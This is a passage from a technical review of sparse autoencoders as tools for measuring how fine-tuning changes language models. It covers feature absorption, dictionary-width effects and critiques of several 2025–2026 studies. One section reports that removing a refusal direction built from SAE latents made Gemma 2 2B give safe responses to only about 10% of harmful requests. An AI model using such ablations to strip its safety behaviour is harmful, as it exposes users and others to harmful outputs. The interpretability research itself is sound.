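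To check that the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues set latent 1085 to zero and measured the model's preference for the correct letter. This changed the preference far more than zeroing any other latent did. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, zeroing the latent had no significant effect.

Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty. As in the earlier example of a token with two concepts, separate latents for "starts with S" and "short" incur an L1 penalty of 2, while one merged latent incurs 1.41. When two concepts only sometimes occur together, a merged latent fits poorly whenever one appears alone. But "short" always starts with S, so the SAE never has to represent the "short" direction by itself.

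Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of hierarchy and reproduced absorption with artificial data. They built activations from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when one feature could occur only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

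### Detecting both with sparse probes

A k-sparse probe is a classifier that may use only k latents. Researchers fit a classifier on all the latents with an L1 penalty, keep the k latents with the largest weights, and fit an ordinary classifier on those alone. If a concept has split across two latents, adding the second noticeably improves the classifier. F1 jumped between k = 1 and k = 2 for the letter L but barely changed for N. Chanin and colleagues counted a split whenever one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03.

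For absorption, they started with the latents that this test had selected and collected the tokens on which none of them fired but which the probe on the full activation classified correctly. They then estimated how much removing each latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and beats the runner-up by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is then

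absorbed tokens / tokens that the full probe classifies correctly

The absorption rate was higher in the 65,000-latent SAEs than in the 16,000-latent ones. It was also higher in SAEs with fewer active latents per token, where splitting was more common too. With more active latents, however, the letter latents fire on more words that begin with other letters. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs that they trained on other models.

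The thresholds were chosen by inspecting examples. The measured absorption rate probably understates how common absorption is, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token and removing it from the original word has little effect.

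### One change counted as one latent or as five

An invented example shows how this affects a measurement of fine-tuning. Suppose a model has a direction g for cooking and five directions, c₁ to c₅, for baking, grilling, frying, soups and salads. All six have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Before fine-tuning, a text about baking has the activation g + c₁. Fine-tuning strengthens only the cooking direction, so the activation becomes 1.5g + c₁. The other four topics follow the same pattern. The test set has equal numbers of texts on each topic.

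The small dictionary has 1,000 latents, including one along g whose value rises from 1 to 1.5 on every text. The large dictionary has 16,000 latents, including one along g and five along (g + cᵢ)/√2. For simplicity, suppose each encoder scores a latent by the dot product of its direction with the activation and keeps only the largest score. On a baking text, the baking latent scores 1.41 before fine-tuning and 1.77 afterwards, while the general cooking latent scores 1 and 1.5. The baking latent scores higher both times, so the general latent's value is zero before and after fine-tuning.

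| Readout | Small dictionary | Large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents changed | 1 | 5 |
| Share of latents changed | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Largest average change in any latent | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Change in the general cooking latent | 0.50 | 0 |

The number of changed latents rises with dictionary width while their share of the dictionary falls, so two researchers using different measures could disagree about which dictionary shows the bigger change. The averages in the third row are smaller because each narrow latent fires on only a fifth of the texts. If the researchers ignored average changes below 0.1, they would find no change in the large dictionary. Rankings would also differ, since an unrelated latent whose average rose by 0.2 would rank second in the small dictionary and first in the large one.

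A researcher who looked up "cooking" in the large dictionary would conclude that fine-tuning had not changed it. Summing the decoded latents only partly corrects this. On a baking text, the large dictionary's reconstruction changes by 0.25g + 0.25c₁, which includes half of the real change in cooking and a change in baking that did not occur. A probe along g would measure the full 0.5.

Dictionary width has also misled researchers in practice, producing an apparent scaling law in a comparison of supervised and reinforcement training. A study of fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B took its measurements at three widths.

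### What a wider dictionary adds

If the larger dictionary only split the smaller one's latents, researchers could recover the coarser description by grouping the pieces. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether it does, using eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be divided further).

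In their first method, SAE stitching, Leask and colleagues add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent contributes information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the combined dictionary represents the same information twice, and they call the added latent a reconstruction latent. It can replace the similar latents in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by cosine similarity instead. They counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below a threshold. The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope, so the shares of novel latents in the two models are not directly comparable.

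Doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 latents produced 657 latents, or 43% of the larger dictionary, with no close counterpart in the smaller one. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fired, the larger SAE's reconstruction error was 0.29 higher than on other inputs, and the smaller SAE's was 0.59 higher. If fine-tuning changed how the model represents "make sure", the larger dictionary could show it as a change in one named latent. In the smaller dictionary, much of the change would probably be part of the reconstruction error.

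Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE, which simple splitting does not explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate the likely cause with a network that represents three colours and three shapes, which are independent of each other. A small SAE can use one latent for each colour and each shape, so two of its six latents fire for a blue square. A larger SAE can use one latent for each of the nine combinations, so only one fires. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no single latent for blue. A fine-tune that strengthened blue would therefore change one latent in the small dictionary and three in the large one.

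To test whether large dictionaries contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They applied one with 2,304 latents to a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152. The meta-SAE represented each of the dictionary's latents as a combination of about four meta-latents on average. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Absorption would produce the last of these.

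Given only the explanations of the meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about the same size as the meta-SAE. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so we can't conclude that the latents in a large dictionary are just sums of those in a small one.

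Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of width is subjective and advise researchers to try several widths and use whichever suits the task. This is good advice for probing or steering, where researchers can score how well each width works. It is harder to follow when the task is to find out what fine-tuning changed, because there is no known answer to score the widths against.

### Latents that persist at every larger width

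Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give the main opposing argument in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M, which they call atoms. If the inputs cover enough combinations of atoms, any smaller dictionary that still represents every activation exactly must sometimes use at least 2K directions. This is a reason to expect an SAE with too few latents for all the atoms to keep the common ones rather than learn new mixtures.

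Their second theorem makes this precise. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the m most common. A dictionary with m latents and the right sparsity approximately recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

for some constant C that doesn't depend on m or M. As the dictionary widens, T(m) shrinks and more atoms qualify, but the earlier ones remain. The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as √m. Peng and colleagues found much higher recovery in simulations.

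Tests of the theory used TopK SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector. A latent is persistent if it has a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary.

| Width | Larger dictionaries to match | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Match with a new seed at the same width, Gemini |
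|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs still had matches after five increases in width, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that wider dictionaries replace general features with ever finer ones. The rows are not equally demanding, since latents in a narrower dictionary must be matched in more larger dictionaries. The last column helps separate the effect of width from that of seed. At 32,768 latents, changing only the seed leaves just 54.5% matched, so seed variation could account for most of the missing latents. At 512 latents, nearly 92% match across seeds, so most of the loss must have come from the changes in width and sparsity.

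Latents that fired more often were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. This is reassuring for changes in common features, but less so for a narrow fine-tune, which may mainly affect rare ones. Even if every latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in the 131,072-latent one, the matches would make up only 3% of the larger dictionary, so a list of changes from it could consist mostly of latents that the smaller one doesn't have.

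Peng and colleagues also revisited the first-letter problem. They followed the Gemini latents closest to "starts with a" and, for each two-letter prefix, measured the share of words on which those latents fired.

| Width | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents the general feature had largely disappeared into more specific ones, as in the invented cooking example, but it returned in the largest dictionary. Peng and colleagues had allowed 32 active latents per text in the narrower SAEs and 128 in the two widest. When they allowed 128 everywhere, the dip disappeared, which suggests that too strict a limit had caused it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had argued in 2025 that the wrong sparsity level leads to the wrong features. However, when Peng and colleagues applied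 the looser limit to the source SAEs in the persistence test, persistence fell in five of six comparisons, for example from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini at 4,096 latents.

This may explain the earlier results. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, width grew 128-fold while the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44. Those dictionaries may have combined features because they could not use more latents at once. But nobody knows the right number of active latents for GPT-2, and Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their theory on the residual streams that most model diffing uses.

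Nor does recovering a feature fix how strongly it reads. Suppose an activation is a·p + b·c, where the specific feature c occurs only with the general feature p. The same activation equals

(a + λb)·p + b·(c − λp)

for any positive λ. Two dictionaries built on these two descriptions have latents that fire on exactly the same inputs. But if λ = ½ and fine-tuning raises b by 1, the general latent stays the same in the first dictionary and rises by ½ in the second. For hierarchical features, Peng and colleagues' theorem guarantees only the firing pattern, so a claim about which latents fire is safer than one about how much they grew.

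### Counts that level off

A coastline gets longer when we measure it with a shorter ruler, and the number of features in a network might likewise keep growing with the dictionary. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, checked whether it does. They did not simply count latents. They computed each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over a sample and then the number of effective features,

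F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four latents with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one latent has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, F is only 1.18, so adding rare latents barely raises F. Splitting a common latent still raises it substantially. If five equally active latents replace one, F and the plain count both rise from 1 to 5.

The test network had 64 hidden neurons and had learned to report whether small groups of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on it. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionaries grew, although a coefficient of 10 suppressed the features altogether. At 0.01, F kept rising across all the widths tested, which they attribute to feature splitting.

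In Gemma Scope, by contrast, splitting was more common in the sparser SAEs. The two results may have different causes. A very weak penalty does little to stop an SAE from spreading one concept over many latents, while a strong one favors a separate latent for each common combination. Bereska and colleagues also tied the encoder and decoder weights, which they note can prevent absorption. A plateau is useful evidence that a count reflects the network, but researchers have to look for one in their own setting. This one came from a very small network with a known task.

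### Which comparisons survive a change of width

Bereska and colleagues accept that absolute counts depend on the SAE, but argue that comparisons remain valid if every network is measured with the same configuration. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) supports this argument for one kind of comparison in language models. It measured how much the set of active latents in Gemma 3 27B changes when a sentence is rewritten. Serbian is useful for this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so the script can change while every word stays the same. Overlap is the number of latents active for both versions divided by the number active for either.

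| What differs between the two versions | Mean overlap, 16,000 latents |
|---|---|
| Script | 0.73 |
| Wording | 0.63 |
| Language | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | 0.39 |

Karne repeated the measurement with SAEs of 262,000 latents. The order of the four comparisons and their pattern across layers were nearly identical, but all the overlaps were lower. The finding that changing the script affects the latents less than changing the language therefore holds at both widths, but the figure of 39% of latents shared across languages applies only to the smaller dictionary. Splitting alone could lower the overlap. If two texts each activate three latents and share two, their overlap is 2/4. If one of the shared latents splits into a different version for each text, the overlap falls to 1/5. Karne checked only these overlaps at the larger width, not the paper's main finding that automatic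 labels often fail to predict when a latent fires on Serbian text.

A ranking is most reliable when the differences are large and the dictionary divides the things being compared about equally finely. Otherwise, it can reverse when the dictionary changes. In the cooking example, suppose a second fine-tune changes two unrelated concepts, each with one latent in both dictionaries. The second fine-tune then changes more latents than the first in the small dictionary (2 versus 1) but fewer in the large one (2 versus 5). Using the same configuration for both fine-tunes would not reveal this problem, but repeating the measurement at a second width would.

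## Fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B: small change in activations, large change in features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used frozen dictionaries to measure what fine-tuning changed in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. Fine-tuning barely changed the direction of the activations but changed the latents a great deal. Chopra concludes that the activations only look stable and that the SAE reveals a large semantic change underneath. The two measurements do differ, but a large semantic change is only one possible explanation.

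### Four fine-tunes, nine frozen dictionaries

Chopra starts from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B and calls it the base model. Its activations have 1,152 entries. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on four tasks: MultiNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), GSM8K (school mathematics), WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) and tool calling (writing structured calls to software). Tool calling had 50 training examples and the others had 2,000 each.

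The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope 2, Google's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 3. Chopra used JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 latents at each of layers 7, 13 and 22. On held-out text from each task, Chopra compared every token's activation before and after fine-tuning, did the same for its latent vector, and averaged the cosines. These are the values at the end of training, with the 262,000-latent SAEs:

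| Task | Raw cosine, layers 7 / 13 / 22 | Latent cosine, layers 7 / 13 / 22 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.992 / 0.960 | 0.874 / 0.830 / 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.993 / 0.968 | 0.894 / 0.909 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.996 / 0.980 | 0.898 / 0.883 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.995 / 0.976 | 0.949 / 0.957 / 0.873 |

The paper's introduction gives latent cosines of 0.900, 0.847 and 0.509 for MultiNLI without naming the SAE width. These numbers match no row of the 262,000-latent results, so they may come from a narrower SAE. Chopra reports that the latents diverge at all three widths, but tabulates the cosines for only one.

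Chopra argues that because the SAE is frozen, any change in the latents reflects a genuine shift in the model's representations. This is correct, since a frozen SAE is a fixed function and can only produce different latents from different activations. But the raw cosine had already established that the activations differ. A large change in the latents also doesn't imply a large change in the model, because a fixed function can turn a small difference in its input into a large difference in its output.

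### How small a change 0.96 is

A cosine of 0.96 sounds like almost no change, but cosine is insensitive to small angles. If two vectors have the same length, the length of their difference, as a share of that length, is √(2 − 2 cos). Applied to the MultiNLI averages, this gives rough sizes for the change:

| Layer | Change in activation | Change in latent vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9% | 50% | 5.6 |
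| 13 | 13% | 58% | 4.6 |
| 22 | 28% | 94% | 3.3 |

At layer 22 the activation moved by more than a quarter of its length, which is not a small change. The latents changed more than the activations at every layer, but the ratio of latent change to activation change was largest at layer 7 and smallest at layer 22. The steep fall in latent cosine at layer 22 is therefore partly due to the larger change in activations there.

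The ratio also varies between tasks. At layer 22, tool calling changed the activations slightly more than WildJailbreak did (0.976 against 0.980) but changed the latents much less (0.873 against 0.707). Both tasks used the same SAE, so the SAE does not multiply every change by a constant. However, the two results come from different test texts, and tool calling had only 13 test examples.

### A shared component can hide a change

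Suppose a token's activation is (10, 2, 0) before fine-tuning and (10, 0, 2) afterwards. The cosine between them is 100/104, or about 0.96. If the first entry is 10 in every activation, it carries no information about the token. Without it, the vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and their cosine is 0.

An SAE can remove such a component. Gemma Scope 2's encoder, for example, subtracts a constant vector from the activation before computing the latents. If that constant is (10, 0, 0) and the latents lie along the three axes, the latent vector changes from (0, 2, 0) to (0, 0, 2), with a cosine of 0. The latent cosine is the better measure here because everything specific to the token has changed, which the raw cosine barely reflects.

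We can work out how large the shared component would have to be to explain the whole gap. Let S be its share of the activation's squared length, and let c be the cosine between the remaining parts. If the shared component is perpendicular to the rest and the lengths don't change,

raw cosine = S + (1 − S)c

With a raw cosine of 0.960 and c = 0.557, the shared component's share S is 0.91. At layers 13 and 7, S is 0.95 and 0.97. If the shared component is that large, the SAE need not have amplified anything.

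The size of the shared component varies between models and layers. The average cosine of 0.36 between Brzozowski and Chung's cluster centres suggests a much smaller share in Pythia-160M. However, *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* excludes a late layer of another small model because the mean dominates its residual stream. Chopra does not report the share for Gemma 3 1B.

### A threshold can exaggerate a change

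Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1 and fine-tuning lowers its value before thresholding (the pre-activation) from 1.01 to 0.99. The latent falls from 1.01 to 0, a change about 50 times as large as the 0.02 change in the pre-activation. With an ordinary ReLU, the latent would have changed by only 0.02. Here the raw cosine is the better measure, because the SAE exaggerates a trivial change.

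How far this lowers the latent cosine depends on the strength of the latents that switch. Suppose 20 latents are active on a token, and fine-tuning replaces ten of them with ten others of the same strength. If all the latents have equal values, the latent cosine falls to 0.50. But if the ten stable latents have a value of 5 and the replaced ones a value of 1, it falls only to 250/260, or 0.96. Threshold crossings can therefore make up most of the changed latents while barely lowering the cosine. For the cosine to fall to 0.557, either the active latents must have fairly similar values or some of the strong ones must have changed. The values of the latents that switched off would help show which happened, but Chopra does not give them.

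### How much latents change without any training

Small prompt edits give a rough baseline because they don't change the model's weights. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) edited 1,000 prompts and compared the latents active on the same final word before and after each edit, using 27 SAEs on eight models, including Gemma 3 1B. Overlap is again the number of latents active in both versions divided by the number active in either.

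| Edit to "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert…" | Mean overlap | Active latents that switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Change "Maya" to "Olivia" | 0.78 | 13% |
| Add a comma after "tickets" | 0.69 | 19% |
| Put an unrelated sentence first | 0.38 | 47% |

Mei and Ma found that a stray comma switches off about a fifth of the active latents several words later. If a fine-tune did the same, a list of the affected latents could make the change look substantial. We can't compare these figures directly with Chopra's because they measure overlap and Chopra's measure cosine similarity. Editing the text also changes the activations themselves, and Mei and Ma's results don't separate that real change from any amplification by the SAE.

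Experiments on TopK SAEs support the threshold mechanism more directly. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) paraphrased sentences and recorded which latents stopped being active. On GPT-2, 94.1% of the latents closest to the cutoff became inactive, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. One latent that had been 0.022 above the cutoff fell from rank 128, the last active rank, to rank 155, although the sentence's meaning was the same. Chopra's JumpReLU SAEs also have a hard cutoff, but the rates may differ.

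Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, studied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 3 270M. Putting an adjective before a noun, as in "yellow shovel", switched off 20 to 60% of the latents originally active on the noun. Many of these latents had been active on the same phrase in earlier layers. For about 80% of that group, the pre-activation at the noun was near zero rather than strongly negative, and the researchers infer that the model had not actively suppressed them. But "near zero" includes any value between the threshold and its negative, so the group contains latents that fell a long way as well as those that only just missed the threshold.

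Dictionary width may also matter. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested how reliably Gemma Scope latents fire on texts similar to those that normally activate them. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Huang and colleagues found that width had almost no effect in GPT-2 once they fixed the number of active latents, but they studied rare latents and dictionaries of at most 12,288 latents. If the Gemma Scope result carries over, Chopra's tabulated cosines come from the width most prone to this instability.

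### Controls that would separate the two explanations

| Control | What it tests | Did Chopra run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine after subtracting the mean activation | Whether a shared component hides the change | No |
| Random perturbation of the same length | How much the SAE amplifies an arbitrary change | No |
| Second run of the same fine-tune | How much of the change is specific to one run | No |
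| Effect on the model's outputs | Whether the changed latents matter to behaviour | No |
| SAEs of other widths | Whether the result depends on one dictionary | Yes, three widths |

The first control should subtract the original model's mean activation from both versions. Subtracting each version's own mean would erase any shift that fine-tuning applied equally to every token. Chopra subtracted the mean of the changes in a later analysis, but this also removes any uniform shift and doesn't address the shared component.

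The random control replaces the fine-tuning change on each token with a vector of equal length in a random direction. In 1,152 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding one 28% as long as the activation gives a raw cosine of about 0.96, the same as MultiNLI at layer 22. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an earlier use of this idea, in which researchers compared the effect of an SAE's reconstruction error with that of a random error of the same length.

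If the random vectors also lowered the latent cosine to about 0.56, the SAE's response to an arbitrary change would be enough to explain the MultiNLI result. If they lowered it only to 0.95, fine-tuning must have moved the activations in directions to which the latents are especially sensitive. The second result would still be inconclusive, because random vectors are a weak baseline. A random change of length 10 spreads over all 1,152 dimensions, so it shifts the pre-activation of a latent with a unit-length encoder direction by only about 0.3, compared with 10 for a change of the same length along that direction. Chopra found that fine-tuning changes are far from evenly spread. For MultiNLI, a single direction accounted for 79% of the variance in the change at layer 7 and 33% at layer 22.

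The type of perturbation affects sparse codes for images as well. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) found that the codes changed more under small warps of an image than under a small step towards a different image, even when the pixels changed by the same amount. A random control should therefore go alongside a more realistic one, such as the change from a paraphrase or from a rerun of the fine-tune, scaled to the same length.

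### A check against principal angles

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, provide a partial check on the same model family. They wanted to know why fine-tuning with a high learning rate, meaning larger weight updates, makes models forget more of their general abilities. Their main measure of change needs no dictionary. They subtract the mean from each version's activations and find the k directions with the most variance in each. They then compute

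mean principal angle = (1/k) Σ arccos σᵢ(Q₁Q₂ᵀ)

The rows of Q₁ and Q₂ are the two sets of directions. The i-th singular value of their product, σᵢ, is the cosine of the i-th angle between the two subspaces. The result is 0 if the subspaces are identical and π/2 if they are perpendicular.

To check this measure, Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on conversations and also recorded the distance between the old and new latent vectors, using 16,000-latent Gemma Scope 2 SAEs at four layers. The two measures were almost perfectly correlated. Both also led to the same main conclusion that, among models with the same training loss, those trained at higher learning rates had changed more.

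This correlation is good evidence that SAE latents can rank fine-tunes by how much they changed the model. It also counts against the idea that changes in the latents are mostly noise from threshold crossings. But the correlation would be just as high if the SAE tripled every change, so we can't use it to determine whether a latent cosine of 0.557 overstates the change.

The two measures agreed in Rofin and colleagues' runs but could disagree for other fine-tunes. If fine-tuning swapped the activations of two tokens, the subspaces would stay the same, so the principal angles would be zero, but the latent vectors of both tokens would change completely.

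### Which latents flipped

Chopra also tried to identify the latents that fine-tuning affects. He found the main directions of the change in activations, moved 500 of the original activations one standard deviation along each direction, and counted the latents that switched on or off. A direction was an outlier if it switched unusually many latents compared with the other directions at that layer. For each outlier, Chopra listed the ten latents that switched most often and had a language model sort their labels into categories.

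WildJailbreak was the only task with more flipped latents at layer 7 than at layer 22, with 30 and 10 respectively. Chopra concludes that safety training acts unusually early in the network. But the method lists ten latents per outlier direction, so these totals reflect only three outliers at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Since an outlier is defined relative to the other directions at its own layer, the number of outliers does not measure how much the layer changed. WildJailbreak's latent cosine was 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, which suggests a larger change at the later layer.

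The results by category are no more reliable. Chopra reports that code-related latents were the largest group at layer 22 after fine-tuning on MultiNLI, which involves no programming, but that group was only four latents out of ten. Some proportions also change with the dictionary. For tool calling at layer 22, the share of flipped latents unrelated to any assistant skill was 42.5% with the 16,000-latent SAE, 26% with the 65,000-latent one and 12% with the 262,000-latent one. The model and the fine-tune were the same each time, so this is basis dependence. Chopra suggests that wider SAEs separate concepts more cleanly and uses the widest for the main results, which is reasonable, but the 12% figure still depends on the SAE as well as the fine-tune.

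### Old features in new places

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) interpret a similar pattern differently in *Feature Drift*. They argue that turning a base model into a chat model mainly changes when existing features fire, rather than creating new ones. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied the SAEs unchanged to the chat versions.

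The old SAEs still reconstructed the activations fairly well. Unexplained variance rose by 7 to 8%, of which about 5% came from switching to chat text and only 2 to 3% from switching to the chat model. A frozen dictionary can fail more badly when the model changes further, so it is useful to check how well it reconstructs the new activations, and Chopra does not report such a check.

To rule out the possibility that the SAEs transferred only because the two models' activations were nearly the same, Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens where the raw cosine was below 0.9. These made up about 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They computed

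explained ratio = error in reconstructing the chat activation / distance between the base and chat activations

with both quantities as mean squared differences. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. Meanwhile, the overlap between the latents active in the two models was only 0.1 to 0.5. The researchers conclude that the chat model uses different features from the same set.

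Neither number is enough to establish this alone. A ratio of 0.5 means that the squared reconstruction error is half as large as the squared difference between the models, so the residual could easily contain a new direction. The overlap needs a baseline, because in Mei and Ma's experiments an unrelated sentence reduced overlap to 0.38 without any training. Galichin and colleagues also measured overlap only on tokens they had selected for large changes.

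Their test of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is stronger because it measures behaviour. They chose the 64 latents whose activation in the chat model rose most from harmless to harmful requests, and combined their decoder directions to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing this vector from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. A vector built from the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests in the base model had much weaker effects, and the two sets shared only five latents.

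These interventions show that directions from the old dictionary can control refusal in the new model. It is less clear whether the base model already had the relevant features. The combined vector had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it missed about three-quarters of that direction's squared length. The chat model was also given prompts in its usual chat format, while the base model was given plain ones, so some of the difference between the two sets of latents may come from formatting. And a dictionary of 65,536 directions can partly reconstruct many vectors, including some the base model never used. To show that fine-tuning reused an existing feature, researchers would also need evidence that the feature did something in the base model.

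## Keeping the old dictionary or retraining it as the model changes

Chopra measured a fine-tuned model with a dictionary from the original model, as did Galichin and colleagues. If fine-tuning adds something that dictionary has no entry for, a researcher who looks only at the latents may miss it.

Retraining the dictionary on the new model can add the missing entry. But retraining also shifts latents whose concepts have not changed, so a comparison of the old and new dictionaries mixes changes in the model with changes that come only from retraining.

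### Base-model SAEs on chat models

Training a new set of SAEs for every fine-tune takes a lot of compute, so researchers tested early on whether SAEs from a base model also work on its chat version. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* found that base SAEs worked reasonably well on a fine-tuned Mistral 7B but got significantly worse on a fine-tuned Gemma 2B by almost every metric. The weights of that first-generation Gemma model differ more than usual between the base and chat versions, which probably explains the failure.

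Base SAEs transfer better on Gemma 2. Galichin and colleagues included two sizes of it among their six models, and also trained SAEs directly on the chat models for comparison. The base SAEs reconstructed chat activations about 9% worse than the chat SAEs did, even though the chat SAEs had trained on only a quarter as many tokens. On Qwen2.5 the base SAEs lost almost nothing, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

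A good average score is weak evidence that the old dictionary has an entry for every direction in the fine-tuned model. Suppose fine-tuning adds a direction that appears on 1% of tokens and makes up 10% of the variance on those tokens. A dictionary that misses it loses only 0.1% of the total variance, which would be hard to notice next to the 2 to 3% that Galichin and colleagues attribute to switching models.

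### A LoRA adapter read through the old SAE

LoRA is a cheap fine-tuning method that leaves the original weight matrices alone and adds to each one the product of two narrow matrices. The rank, which is the width of the narrow matrices, limits how complex the update can be. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on Gemma 2 9B, using 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. The paper then subtracts the base model's activation from the adapted model's on each token, passes the difference Δ through a Gemma Scope SAE, and computes

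relative error = ‖Δ − Δ̂‖ / ‖Δ‖

The Gemma Scope SAEs scored between 1.13 and 2.46 at every layer and rank, where lower is better. This is worse than an SAE that always outputs zero, which would score 1. SAEs trained on the differences scored 0.34 to 0.65. Prasanth K concludes that auditors who rely on base-model SAEs may miss much of what an adapter does.

However, the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained to reconstruct whole activations, not differences between them. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 5 and fine-tuning raises its pre-activation from 10 to 12. If we encode the two activations separately, the latent rises by 2. If we encode the difference, the pre-activation is about 2, which is below the threshold, so the latent's value is 0.

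An SAE also adds its constant vector c to every reconstruction. This cancels if we subtract one reconstruction from another, but not if the SAE reconstructs the difference directly. If the output were a fixed vector of length L, perpendicular to the difference, the relative error e would be √(1 + L²/‖Δ‖²), and so

L = ‖Δ‖ √(e² − 1)

We can apply this formula to the published averages to see whether a fixed output would explain the errors. Each range covers the four ranks.

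| Layer | Length of the difference | Relative error | Implied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18–22 | 2.15–2.46 | 41–42 |
| 10 | 35–40 | 1.46–1.57 | 41–44 |
| 22 | 81–93 | 1.13–1.18 | 49–50 |
| 32 | 186–195 | 1.26–1.49 | 144–214 |
| 38 | 321–345 | 1.13–1.22 | 174–229 |

At layers 5, 10 and 22, the implied length is almost the same for all four adapters. We would expect this if the SAE gave much the same output for every adapter and that output pushed the error above 1. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that the largest errors, at layer 5, come mainly from the choice of input. At layers 32 and 38, the implied length grows with rank, so a fixed output can't fully explain the errors there. A fairer test would encode the two activations separately and measure how well the difference between their reconstructions matches the difference between the activations.

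The paper's other evidence has a similar problem. The decoder directions of the difference SAEs had an average cosine of 0.071 with their nearest Gemma Scope direction. The nearest of 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.067, but Prasanth K compares the result with the expected value for random vectors, which is about zero. The principal angles between the two dictionaries' main subspaces averaged 74 degrees, and random subspaces of the same size would average about 77. The two dictionaries are about as unrelated as they would be by chance. Since Prasanth K did not compare two independently trained SAEs on the base model, we don't know how much of the mismatch the adapter caused.

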